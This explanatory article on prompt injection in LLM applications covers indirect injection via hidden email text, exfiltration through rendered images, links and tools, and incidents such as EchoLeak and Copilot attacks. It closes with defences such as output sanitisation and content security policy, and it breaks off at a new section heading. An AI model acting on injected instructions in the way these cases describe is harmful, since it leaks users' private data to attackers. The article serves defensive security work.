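# Prompt injection in LLM applications: whether to fix the model or the software around it

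## What prompt injection is and what surrounds the model

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. It happens when a model follows text from an untrusted party as if that text were an instruction. The text can be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a job applicant's CV, and it can be ordinary sentences with no code. The result is a wrong or silly answer if the model can only reply with text, but a model that can also read private files and send messages may send those files to a stranger.

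The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by attacker. In direct prompt injection, the system's own user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, someone who isn't using the system alters a document, web page or other resource that the model will read for a user. The indirect form is the bigger worry for products that handle private data, because the person whose data is at risk has done nothing unusual and may never see the injected text.

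The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) pointed out that people were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to a customer's text, and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They noted that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker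 was the person typing.

Willison (2025) complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean a user tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. He had used the term to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

Security practitioners take prompt injection seriously, though few incidents are publicly recorded. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put it first in its August 2026 list for LLM applications, as it had in both earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers had easier ways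 in, and incident numbers alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Anything the model should take into account during a conversation must be in that sequence. So when a product asks a model to summarise a document, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the document are all, in Willison's phrase, "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

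Chat models take their input as messages with roles, which *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Tags mark where each message begins. The model is supposed to put the system prompt's instructions above the user's, and to treat a tool result, such as a fetched web page, as information rather than instructions. But the tags are tokens too, and the model follows these rules only as far as it has been trained to. The server software that turns text into tokens can encode forged tags as ordinary text, but Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that the usual setting for this missed the tags around tool output in 33 of the 67 configurations they examined.

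*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how well the training works by examining models' internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise from that activity which tag surrounded a given token. They then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, because the model was going by how the text sounded. Those figures come from one open-weight model, but the pattern held in others. The probe's measurements also tracked behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from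 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

A theoretical argument points the same way. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the first step of processing, the embedding, in which the model replaces each token with a list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it, and nothing attached to those numbers records who did. Suppose an ideal observer has to guess from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, with both cases equally common. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

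½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.9 leaves an error rate of 5%. Only complete separation brings it to zero.

For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the deeper representations in the network, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than derive it. The theorem also concerns only perfect prevention and does not estimate how often a well-trained model will fail. It does not apply to designs that enforce a separation by construction, for example with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with an outside program that decides which tools may run. Ordinary models have no such separation built in, but *ASIDE* (2025) describes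 a design that adds some by rotating the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions.

### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Databases had a similar problem, which is now largely solved. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, for example to find the user whose name the visitor typed. A visitor who types a quotation mark in the right place ends the name early, and the database reads the rest of the input as commands. Parameterised queries solve this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately, so the database treats it as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains.

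In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 variant already had both slots, but it still followed instructions placed in the data slot. By April 2023, he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its author, a technical director named as David C, had noticed that people experienced in web security kept assuming the two were alike. He grants that they look similar: a recruiter's system that scores CVs can act on an instruction hidden in a CV, much as a database can act on a command hidden in a name. But a database engine handles commands and stored values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. In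 a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or labelling the data for it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its privileges for them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix removes the confusion. He concludes that designers should limit the likelihood of prompt injection and the damage it can do, and that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

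Not every authority classifies the problem his way. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, places it under command injection, the family he warns against, and rates cleaning user-controlled input as highly effective. In the entry's example, a program prompts a model to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers, and an attacker adds another request after the second number. The fix is to reject any input that does not have the form of a catalogue number. This works for numbers, but an email has no such form to check, and a sentence addressed to the model is valid email text. The NCSC's account is therefore the better guide for products that read free text.

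Cross-site scripting (XSS) belongs to the same family. A web page contains markup, which is text that the browser treats as instructions, such as to load an image or run a script. If a site inserts a visitor's comment into the page unchanged, any script in the comment runs in every reader's browser with the site's authority. Sites can prevent this by encoding the comment so that the browser displays any markup as characters instead of acting on it. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat XSS and SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". LLM products can face both XSS and prompt injection because they usually display the model's answer in a web page. The program in MITRE's example encodes the answer before displaying it, which protects the reader's browser but doesn't stop the model from answering the attacker's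 extra request.

### The parts of an LLM product

The model is one component among several. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts prompts, retrieval, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of an LLM system. Four parties share control of them. The model maker trains the language model. The application developer builds the product around it, and is sometimes the same company, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. The deploying organisation is the customer that switches the product on for its staff or users and connects its data. The user asks for things. In the order in which a piece of outside text travels through them, the parts are these:

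| Part | What happens there | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content sources | Emails, web pages and files wait to be read | Anyone who can write to them; the deploying organisation or the user decides which to connect |
| Prompt assembly | Code joins the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched content | Application developer |
| Model | The model writes an answer, or a request to use a tool | The model maker trains it; the application developer chooses it |
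| Tool calls | Code carries out the request, such as a search or a sent email | The application developer writes the tools; the deploying organisation grants permissions; the user may approve single actions |
| Output processing | Code turns the model's text into a web page, or passes it to another program | Application developer |
| Browser | The page appears and loads its images and scripts | The application developer writes the page and its rules; the user's browser enforces them |

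When an application assembles a prompt, it combines trusted and untrusted text into a single text. Many products do this by filling in a template, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the resulting boundary between the two as "purely textual".

The steps can also repeat. In an agent, a product that lets the model take several steps on its own, the result of each tool call goes back into the model's input and the cycle starts again. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes developer and user prompts as generally trusted and tool results as untrusted, with all of them held in a single memory. An instruction that arrives in the first round can therefore affect every later round.

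### An assistant that reads an inbox

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail, and an employee asks it each morning to summarise new messages. Today one message contains a six-digit security code for signing in to the payroll system. Another, from a stranger, looks like a sales pitch but also contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which the employee can't see. The assistant's software extracts the words and ignores the colour, so the model receives the paragraph along with everything else. The paragraph contains an instruction to find the security code and send it to the stranger.

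In 2023, Greshake and colleagues foresaw that attackers could deliver injections by email, and found that text invisible to the user could steer the Bing assistant when it read a web page. In the inbox example, the attack succeeds if it achieves exfiltration, the movement of private data out to an attacker. Exfiltration requires a sink, a point where the model's output has an effect. This assistant has two possible sinks. If it has a tool for sending mail, the model can request a message to the stranger. If the page that displays the summary also displays images, the model can write an image into the summary whose web address contains the code. The employee's browser then sends the code to the stranger's server when it requests the image, without anyone clicking.

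The leak could stop at any of these points:

1. Before the model reads the email, the application can leave out mail from unknown senders, or run an input classifier, a separate model that scans incoming content for injections.
2. In the model, the maker's training may lead it to ignore the paragraph and summarise the sales pitch. This is the model-level fix.
3. In the product's design, the developer can leave out the sending tool, which a summariser hardly needs, or the company can keep messages with security codes out of the assistant's reach.
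4. At the tool call, code can refuse any recipient who is not on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, or ask the employee first.
5. In output processing, the application can strip the image from the summary, which is a form of output sanitisation.
6. In the browser, a content security policy, a rule sent with the page, can forbid images from unknown servers.

The classifier and the trained model both rely on judgement, which will sometimes be wrong. An allowlist or a browser rule is a deterministic control, which means ordinary code enforces it in the same way whatever the stranger got the model to write. But each control blocks only the routes it was written for. Stripping images, for example, doesn't stop data from leaving in mail sent through a tool, which needs a separate check on recipients. A filter on destinations also can't stop an attack that doesn't need to send data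 anywhere, such as a hidden paragraph that only gets the model to write a false summary, say one that leaves out a warning from the bank.

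## The case for fixing it in the application

Even if a model sometimes follows a stranger's instructions, developers can still limit what its output is able to do. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), Joseph Thacker argued that the real flaw is usually in what the application allows that output to do. Thacker, who reports security bugs to companies for rewards, used to treat prompt injection as a bug in its own right but now describes it as a delivery mechanism. The injected text gets the attacker's request into the application, but the harm comes when the application loads an image, sends an email or fetches a web page that it should have blocked.

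A developer can use a deterministic control to guarantee that an application never sends mail to an unknown address, whereas nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every injection. The developer can add this control without waiting for the model maker, and it still works if the application switches to another model.

### Three bugs with different fixes

Thacker's examples draw on bugs he has found, and they all involve an imagined email assistant much like the one in the inbox example. In each, the attacker sends an email asking the model to pass on a summary of the inbox, but the data gets out in a different way.

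One bug is the image leak from the inbox example, in which the browser sends the data out when it loads an image. Thacker's fix is to ask the user before loading anything from outside, or to set a strict content security policy.

In another, the model uses the assistant's mail tool to send the summary to the attacker. A content security policy has no effect on mail. Thacker proposes that the user approve every outgoing message. That depends on people reading what they approve, but in a study by the AI company Anthropic that Willison cites, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

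In the last bug, the model uses a page-fetching tool to request a page on the attacker's server and puts the summary in the address. The user's browser plays no part, and there is no outgoing message to approve. Thacker considers it safest to give the model no web access. Failing that, the application can ask the user to approve each request, or fetch only addresses that the user supplied. Anthropic used a rule like the latter in its Claude chatbot but also let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used those links to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow such links.

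Developers also have to consider these routes together. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email its own user without approval. Willison noted in May 2026 that even these emails could leak data when the user opened them, because they could contain external images.

All three of Thacker's bugs start with the same injection, but fixing one leaves the other two, so he objects when companies treat such reports as duplicates. He thinks developers should tell the model in its system prompt to ignore instructions in emails, because this helps. But he expects attackers to get around it, and compares relying on it to playing whack-a-mole.

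### How often the application is at fault

Thacker puts the share of cases that fit his argument at "around 95%". This is an estimate, with no dataset behind it.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a dataset, in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source AI software, and five researchers checked them by hand and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a language model's behaviour. In 20 of these, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven it let the model choose a tool or fill in the tool's settings. In four it displayed the model's output unsafely, and in three it mishandled the output while parsing it or passing it to other code.

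All 41 fit Thacker's description, but this is weaker support than it looks because vulnerability databases record flaws in software that somebody can patch. A summary that leaves out something important would rarely get an entry, so we can't tell from these records how common such cases are.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) applied the risk categories from OWASP's 2025 list to 100 security advisories on the software-hosting site GitHub, allowing several labels for each advisory. Eighteen advisories involved prompt injection, and 13 of those also involved unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive freedom for the model to act, or both. The underlying coding errors were familiar, and the researchers found no new class specific to LLMs. They didn't label any advisory as misinformation, but they caution that this may reflect what people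 report.

Testers who attack products before release see a similar pattern. In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI red team published its three most significant findings from dozens of applications: running code written by the model, setting the wrong permissions on documents the model can retrieve, and displaying images or links from the model's output. The team was still finding the last flaw even though researchers had known since mid-2023 that displaying images could leak data.

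A fix in the application also has to be in the right place, usually the sink. Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to repair the 41 flaws and compared the results with the developers' own patches. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, an attacker could get the model to write a database query that created files. A coding agent blocked queries containing certain keywords, which also blocked harmless queries with "attach" in a name. The developers instead used a database feature to forbid the dangerous operation itself. In a chat program that displayed unsafe markup, an agent cleaned ordinary messages but missed some that took another path through the code. The developers cleaned everything at the point of display.

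On average, the coding agents fixed only 25.8% of the flaws without breaking the program. The developers' patches changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in LLM software. These fixes can be reliable, but they are not always easy to write.

### Why not use another model as a guard

An application developer could also try to stop injections with a second model that scans incoming text for attacks or checks the main model's answer for signs of one. Willison (2022) rejected this idea in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, five days after he named the problem. The second model also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so the attacker can write instructions for both models, as Willison's favourite example did in a single message.

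He also expected false alarms. Early web forums tried to stop cross-site scripting by deleting anything that looked like HTML, so users couldn't discuss HTML there. In the same way, a translation service that rejects injections couldn't translate an article about prompt injection.

His main objection is that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Developers make mistakes with SQL injection too, but they know a fix that is certain to work, whereas they can't tell whether adding a second model has fixed prompt injection.

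How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. Willison allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications, and that a strange answer may not matter at all if only the user sees it. In 2022 the only remedy he trusted was the interface with separate slots for instructions and data, which model makers would have had to provide. He was not arguing for the fixes that Thacker now recommends. In 2024 he added that system prompts had not turned out to be a fully reliable version of that interface.

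Willison has since partly changed his mind. In June 2026, after about 2,000 people had made 6,000 failed attempts to get secrets out of an email assistant, he wrote that the AI companies' training does seem to make injection much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against its newest models in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier model checks actions before they run. Willison said he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted more independent confirmation.

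Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison agreed with him that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract attackers is in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. Willison later accepted that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model hadn't followed any malicious instruction from the website. That makes it poor evidence about injection rates, but it illustrates why he prefers limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. His advice in 2026 is thus close to Thacker's, even though he thinks better of trained models than he did in 2022.

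### When the wrong answer is the harm

Thacker names an exception to his argument. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read its security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker plants text in the logs that gets the model to ignore a real intrusion. The harm is the missing alert, since no data leaves and no tool runs. Thacker sees no design that prevents this except having a person review everything, which defeats the purpose of the assistant. He would call this a vulnerability in itself. He advises improving the system prompt, the input filters and the model's training, and accepting the remaining risk.

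Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this situation. Attackers write parts of a security log, for example when they choose the username for a failed login. The researchers added injections to synthetic records of attacks and asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted an injection as successful if the model called the attack benign, played it down, left it out or advised doing nothing. Injections succeeded on an average of 26.6% of malicious records with no special defence, and on 11.8% with the strongest defence.

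That defence combined a warning in the prompt with ordinary code that forced the model's answer into a fixed set of labels or prepared sentences. The code worked as intended, but "benign" was a permitted answer, and the code did not check whether an answer was true. Injections written to look as if they came from someone in authority got 68% of malicious records classified as benign with no defence and 33% with the restricted answers. For summaries, injections that imitated the structure of a trusted log succeeded 96% of the time with no defence and 38% with the restriction.

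A current model might do much better than GPT-4o mini, and cruder injections that told the model to disregard its instructions never worked in the classification task. Any such improvement would come from the model, so this is a case where fixing the model matters most. Application design can reduce the problem a little. For example, a developer could let the assistant raise new alerts but never dismiss those from existing detection rules. This would make the company safer, but its staff would still have to read all the alerts they had hoped to avoid.

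The exception also applies to much more than security logs. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outgoing network requests to stop data leaks, and Willison praised it in June 2026 because it doesn't rely on an AI system's judgement. But OpenAI warns that an injection could still affect the accuracy of a response.

In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Instructions hidden in a source document got Copilot to alter the user's draft and copy the instructions into it, so that they could spread further. After 144 days to work on a fix, Microsoft still had none for the whole class of attack. The sink here is the user's document, and Microsoft can't close it without removing the feature. Thacker's 95% could be about right for the bugs people hunt for and report, but too high as a share of the harm injection can do.

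### Does it matter what people call it?

A day after Thacker's post, his friend Daniel Miessler (2025) replied in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* that it is one. He compares it to the Pope's job, which requires walking among thousands of strangers. This makes the Pope vulnerable, even though everyone accepts the risk. Similarly, an application may need a model that can't reliably separate instructions from data, but whoever assesses the application's risks should still count that as a vulnerability.

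Miessler also points out that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, though it too comes from confusing data with commands. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. The CVE system is the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA argues that in SQL injection the database works as designed and the application is at fault, so an entry for a manipulated model should likewise normally name the application. This conclusion suits NVIDIA, which makes AI models, but it also argues, reasonably, that an entry for a weakness common to all models wouldn't help anyone find and fix a particular flaw.

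Much of this disagreement is about the word "vulnerability". Miessler doesn't dispute any of Thacker's three fixes, and he agrees that people who report bugs for rewards should show a specific attack and its impact. Thacker accepts that injection itself may be unavoidable. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could contribute to vulnerabilities. By that definition, both can be right, because the model has a weakness, and the application has a vulnerability if it lets an attacker use that weakness to do harm.

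The choice of word can still affect which fix a company makes. Thacker worries that a team that thinks of the injection as the bug may reword the system prompt and leave the image route open. But a team that thinks only of the image route may fix it, close the report and later add a calendar tool that gives the same injection a new way out. Under Miessler's label, the weakness would still be on the team's list of risks when it adds the tool. He also hopes the label will keep people looking for new designs, such as signed instructions or separation in hardware.

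Recent vulnerability records combine the two views. GitLab classified a flaw in its software as prompt injection in October and fixed it by releasing new versions, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, classified a flaw in its Kiro Web coding service as both command injection and prompt injection, according to a record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. An attacker could run commands in a subscriber's development environment, but only if the agent was using certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. AWS fixed the flaw and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

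## How output sanitisation and content security policy stop a leak

Developers have two main ways to close the image route in the inbox example. Output sanitisation removes the image from the answer before the page displays it, while a content security policy (CSP) makes the browser refuse the request for the image. Both are deterministic controls that act after the model has written its answer. The position of each control between the model and the screen determines what it catches.

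### From text to a network request

Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks make words bold and a hash sign starts a heading. An image consists of an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and an address in round brackets. A product's logo might look like this:

`![Logo](/logo.png)`

So far this is only text. A typical chat product then handles it as follows:

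1. Server software joins the model's tokens into text and sends it to the frontend, the part of the application that displays output. It usually does this in pieces while the model is still writing.
2. A parser reads the Markdown and builds a tree, in which each paragraph, link or image is a separate node.
3. A renderer converts the tree into HTML, the markup language of web pages. The logo becomes `<img src="/logo.png" alt="Logo">`.
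4. A sanitiser, if the developer has included one, removes any HTML that the developer hasn't permitted.
5. The frontend adds the result to the page.
6. The browser finds the image element and requests the picture from the server at that address, unless the page's CSP forbids it.

The data leaks in the last step, when the browser loads a picture. A web page usually contains only the addresses of its pictures, so the browser automatically requests each one before displaying it. An address can end with a question mark and extra text, which ordinary sites use for details such as the picture's size. The server receives this text with the request and can store it. If the model has written a picture address on the stranger's server with the payroll code at the end, the stranger has the code as soon as the request arrives, even if the server sends no picture back.

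The sanitiser has to run before every page update, because many frontends display the answer while the model is still generating it. The browser can request an image as soon as its element appears, so a filter that waits for the complete answer may remove the image only after the request has leaked the data.

### Cleaning the answer

The simplest way to make output safe is to encode it, as sites already do to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), by replacing special characters with codes that only display them. The right codes depend on where the text will appear, so *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in OWASP's list of risks, recommends context-aware encoding. For example, a quotation mark is harmless in a paragraph, but in an image's description, which HTML encloses in quotation marks, it can end the description early. The text after it can then give the image new properties,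 including one that runs a script.

A developer could encode the whole answer, but users would then see raw asterisks instead of bold words. Chat products usually display formatting, so they have to turn some of the model's text into real markup. If the developer encodes the answer first and then parses the Markdown, any HTML tags become harmless text, which helps against XSS. But this does little to stop the image leak, because the Markdown for an image contains no HTML tag, so it survives the encoding and the parser turns it into a real image.

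An allowlist sanitiser filters the HTML that the renderer produces, keeping only the elements on the developer's list, such as paragraphs, tables and bold text. It filters each element's attributes in the same way. This is safer than a list of forbidden elements, because it also removes dangerous ones that the developer has forgotten or never heard of. But a list written only to prevent XSS may well permit images from a stranger's server, because they run no script. To stop the leak, the developer has to take images off the list or accept them only from known servers.

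Some developers instead search the model's text for anything that looks like an image and delete it. This is unreliable because Markdown has several ways to write the same image. The address can follow the description directly or appear at the end of the document under a label, and many parsers also accept HTML tags. A text pattern that catches one form can miss another. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, exploited this weakness.

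Filtering the parsed tree avoids this problem. However the model wrote the image, the parser produces an image node with the address in a fixed place. The developer's code can check the server's name against an allowlist and replace the image with its description if the server isn't listed. The application has to render the page from that same tree, since a second parser might find an image where the first found none. As in the chat program that Ma and colleagues examined, the check should also run as close to the display as possible, so that no message can bypass it.

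### Proxies, link warnings and frames

Products that need pictures from many sites, for example to show search results, can use an image proxy. This is a server that fetches each picture and passes it on, so the user's browser never contacts the original site. The proxy hides the user's network address from the site, but it doesn't necessarily stop the leak, because a proxy that fetches whatever address the model wrote will itself deliver the payroll code to the site.

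A proxy can create a new risk if it can reach machines inside the company's network that outsiders can't. An attacker who chooses the address it fetches can then make it send requests to those machines, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A proxy protects private data only if it restricts what it fetches, for example to known sites or to addresses that came from the application's own search results and not from the model's text.

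Links need different treatment because a link normally sends nothing until the user clicks it. The browser then sends the whole address, including anything the model added at the end. A frontend can show the full destination and ask the user to confirm, but this helps only if the user can see what the address contains. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injected email make the assistant search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters that are invisible on screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery. A warning that displayed such an address as ordinary text would have looked fine, so the frontend has to show hidden characters visibly or refuse them. Amazon stopped displaying links altogether in Amazon Q for Business after a similar problem.

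Sanitising is less useful when the user has asked for a working program. Some assistants write web pages, interactive charts or small tools, which stop working if a sanitiser removes their scripts. The usual solution is a sandboxed frame, a page inside the page with reduced permissions. The developer lets the frame run scripts but has the browser treat it as a separate site, so its code can't read the surrounding chat or use the user's login there.

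The frame can still contact other servers. If the model has put private sales figures into a chart, a script in the chart can send them out without reading anything else. A sandbox protects the rest of the page from the generated code, but the frame also needs a CSP to protect the data inside it.

### When the answer becomes code

Programs other than web browsers may also treat the model's answer as instructions. OWASP's central advice is to "treat the model as any other user", which means checking its output before another program acts on it. Anyone who influences the model's input can influence its output, so an application that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever receives it.

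The most common cases are these:

| Where the output goes | What can go wrong | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | A script runs in the reader's browser | Encode or sanitise the output, and add a CSP |
| Database | A query reads, changes or deletes data it shouldn't | Use parameterised queries and a database account with few rights |
| System shell or code interpreter | The attacker's commands run on the server | Avoid passing output there, or run it on an isolated machine |
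| File path | The program opens a file outside the intended folder | Work out the final path and check that it is inside the folder |
| Email template | Recipients get phishing text or a script | Encode the output for HTML email |
| Terminal | Control codes hide or change what the user sees | Display control codes as visible characters |

A script in a web page can do more than leak one conversation. Rehberger reports that such a flaw in DeepSeek's chat product let an attacker take over a user's account completely.

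Parameterised queries are a full solution only when the developer writes the query and the model supplies a value, such as a customer's name. In one OWASP example, a user asks a chat feature to write a query that deletes every table in the database. The model writes the entire command, so separating values from commands doesn't help. The developer has to limit what any query can do, for example by running queries through a database account that can read only certain tables and can't change anything.

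Shell commands raise the same difficulty. A program can safely pass a file name from the model to a fixed command if it keeps the name separate from the command. But a coding agent exists to run commands that the model has written, and no encoding will make an arbitrary command safe. In May, The Hacker News (2026) listed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's widely used toolkit for building LLM applications, that could let a prompt injection run code on the host machine.

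Many coding assistants run in a terminal, a text window that responds to special codes for changing colours or moving the cursor. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a code that turns text white, making it invisible on a white background. Rehberger notes that a model can also produce such codes after an injection, and that they can leak data or put text on the user's clipboard. Displaying each code as ordinary characters prevents this.

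OWASP's August 2026 list moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the entry also grew to cover terminals and programs that automatically fetch pictures or other resources named in a model's output. Invicti attributes the drop to the other risks becoming more urgent. A vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the ranking, so the lower place is not good evidence that these flaws have become rarer.

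### How a browser applies a content security policy

W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft from the body that sets web standards, describes how CSP works. When a server sends a page, it can include a policy in the headers, which are lines of information sent with the page that the user doesn't see. The policy consists of directives, each of which covers one kind of activity and usually lists the permitted sources, such as a server's name, `'self'` for the site the page came from, or `'none'`.

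Before a request reaches the network, the browser finds the directive that governs it and blocks the request if its address doesn't match anything on that directive's list of allowed sources. The browser repeats the check whenever a server redirects the request. If a page has several policies, a request must satisfy all of them, so adding a policy can only make the rules stricter. Developers can also send a trial policy that reports violations without blocking anything.

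Five directives matter most for a chat product:

| Directive | What it governs |
| --- | --- |
| `img-src` | Where images may come from |
| `connect-src` | Where scripts on the page may send requests or open connections |
| `script-src` | Which script files may load, whether scripts written into the page may run, and whether a script may turn text into new code |
| `frame-src` | Which pages may load inside frames |
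| `form-action` | Where forms may send the information entered in them |

Another directive, `default-src`, supplies a list for most kinds of loading the developer hasn't specified. It is the fallback for the first four directives in the table but not for `form-action`, which the developer has to set separately.

W3C warns that a policy without `default-src` can't prevent exfiltration, because some requests have no specific directive of their own. One example is prefetching, in which the browser loads something early because the user may need it soon. W3C also says that a policy protects against leaks only as well as its least restrictive list of allowed sources. If a developer forbids everything by default but allows images from any server, an attacker can still send data out through image requests.

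The draft describes CSP as an additional layer of defence, not a replacement for checking input and encoding output. One reason to keep both is that CSP blocks an image but leaves a broken element in the answer, while a sanitiser can replace it with something sensible. CSP also covers every image on the page, including any added by code whose output the developer forgot to sanitise.

### A policy for the inbox assistant

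Suppose the assistant's page gets its scripts and styles from the company's own server and shows photographs of colleagues from a separate photo service. The company could send this policy, written here on several lines to make it easier to read:

```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self';
style-src 'self';
img-src 'self' photos.example;
connect-src 'self';
frame-src 'none';
form-action 'self';
base-uri 'none'
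```

The first line blocks everything that `default-src` covers, and the following lines make the exceptions that the page needs. The last line stops injected markup from changing the base address that the browser uses to complete relative URLs. Without it, an attacker could make the page's own relative links lead to another server.

The employee asks for the morning summary, and the answer begins with a message from a colleague. The page includes her photograph from the photo service. The browser checks the image request against `img-src`, finds the service on the list and sends the request. If the photo service redirected the request to a server not on the list, the browser would check the new address against the same list and block it.

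Further down, the summary contains the image that the stranger requested in the hidden paragraph, with the payroll code at the end of the image's address. The browser checks `img-src` again, finds that the stranger's server isn't on the list, and blocks the request before anything is sent. The employee sees at most a broken image.

If developers ask browsers to report violations, each report includes the blocked address. W3C's procedure removes some parts of the address, such as a password, but keeps the text after the question mark. The company's own logs would therefore contain the payroll code, and staff with access to them could see it.

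Finally, the model writes a link labelled "View invoice", which leads to the stranger's server and also has the code at the end of its address. When the employee clicks it, the browser treats the request as navigation to a new page, and no directive in this policy restricts where an ordinary link can lead. The draft's check for `form-action` explicitly allows any navigation that isn't a form submission. The browser therefore opens the stranger's page and sends the code to the stranger's server.

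The company could have the sanitiser remove links to unknown sites or add a warning to them. It could also keep the email's links out of the assistant's summary, which can be useful without them, and show them only when the employee opens the email itself.

If the company later lets the assistant draw interactive charts in frames, it will need to revisit the policy. When the frontend writes a chart's code directly into a frame, the browser gives the frame a copy of the surrounding page's policy, a rule W3C included so that nobody could escape a policy by opening a frame. The copied policy would stop the chart's scripts from running. Loading the chart from a separate address with its own policy is safer than loosening the policy for the whole page, because the separate policy can allow the chart's scripts but no outside connections. `default-src` doesn't cover the direct connections that browsers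 use in video calls either, and W3C's draft has a separate `webrtc` directive for those.

### Bing Chat and the products that followed

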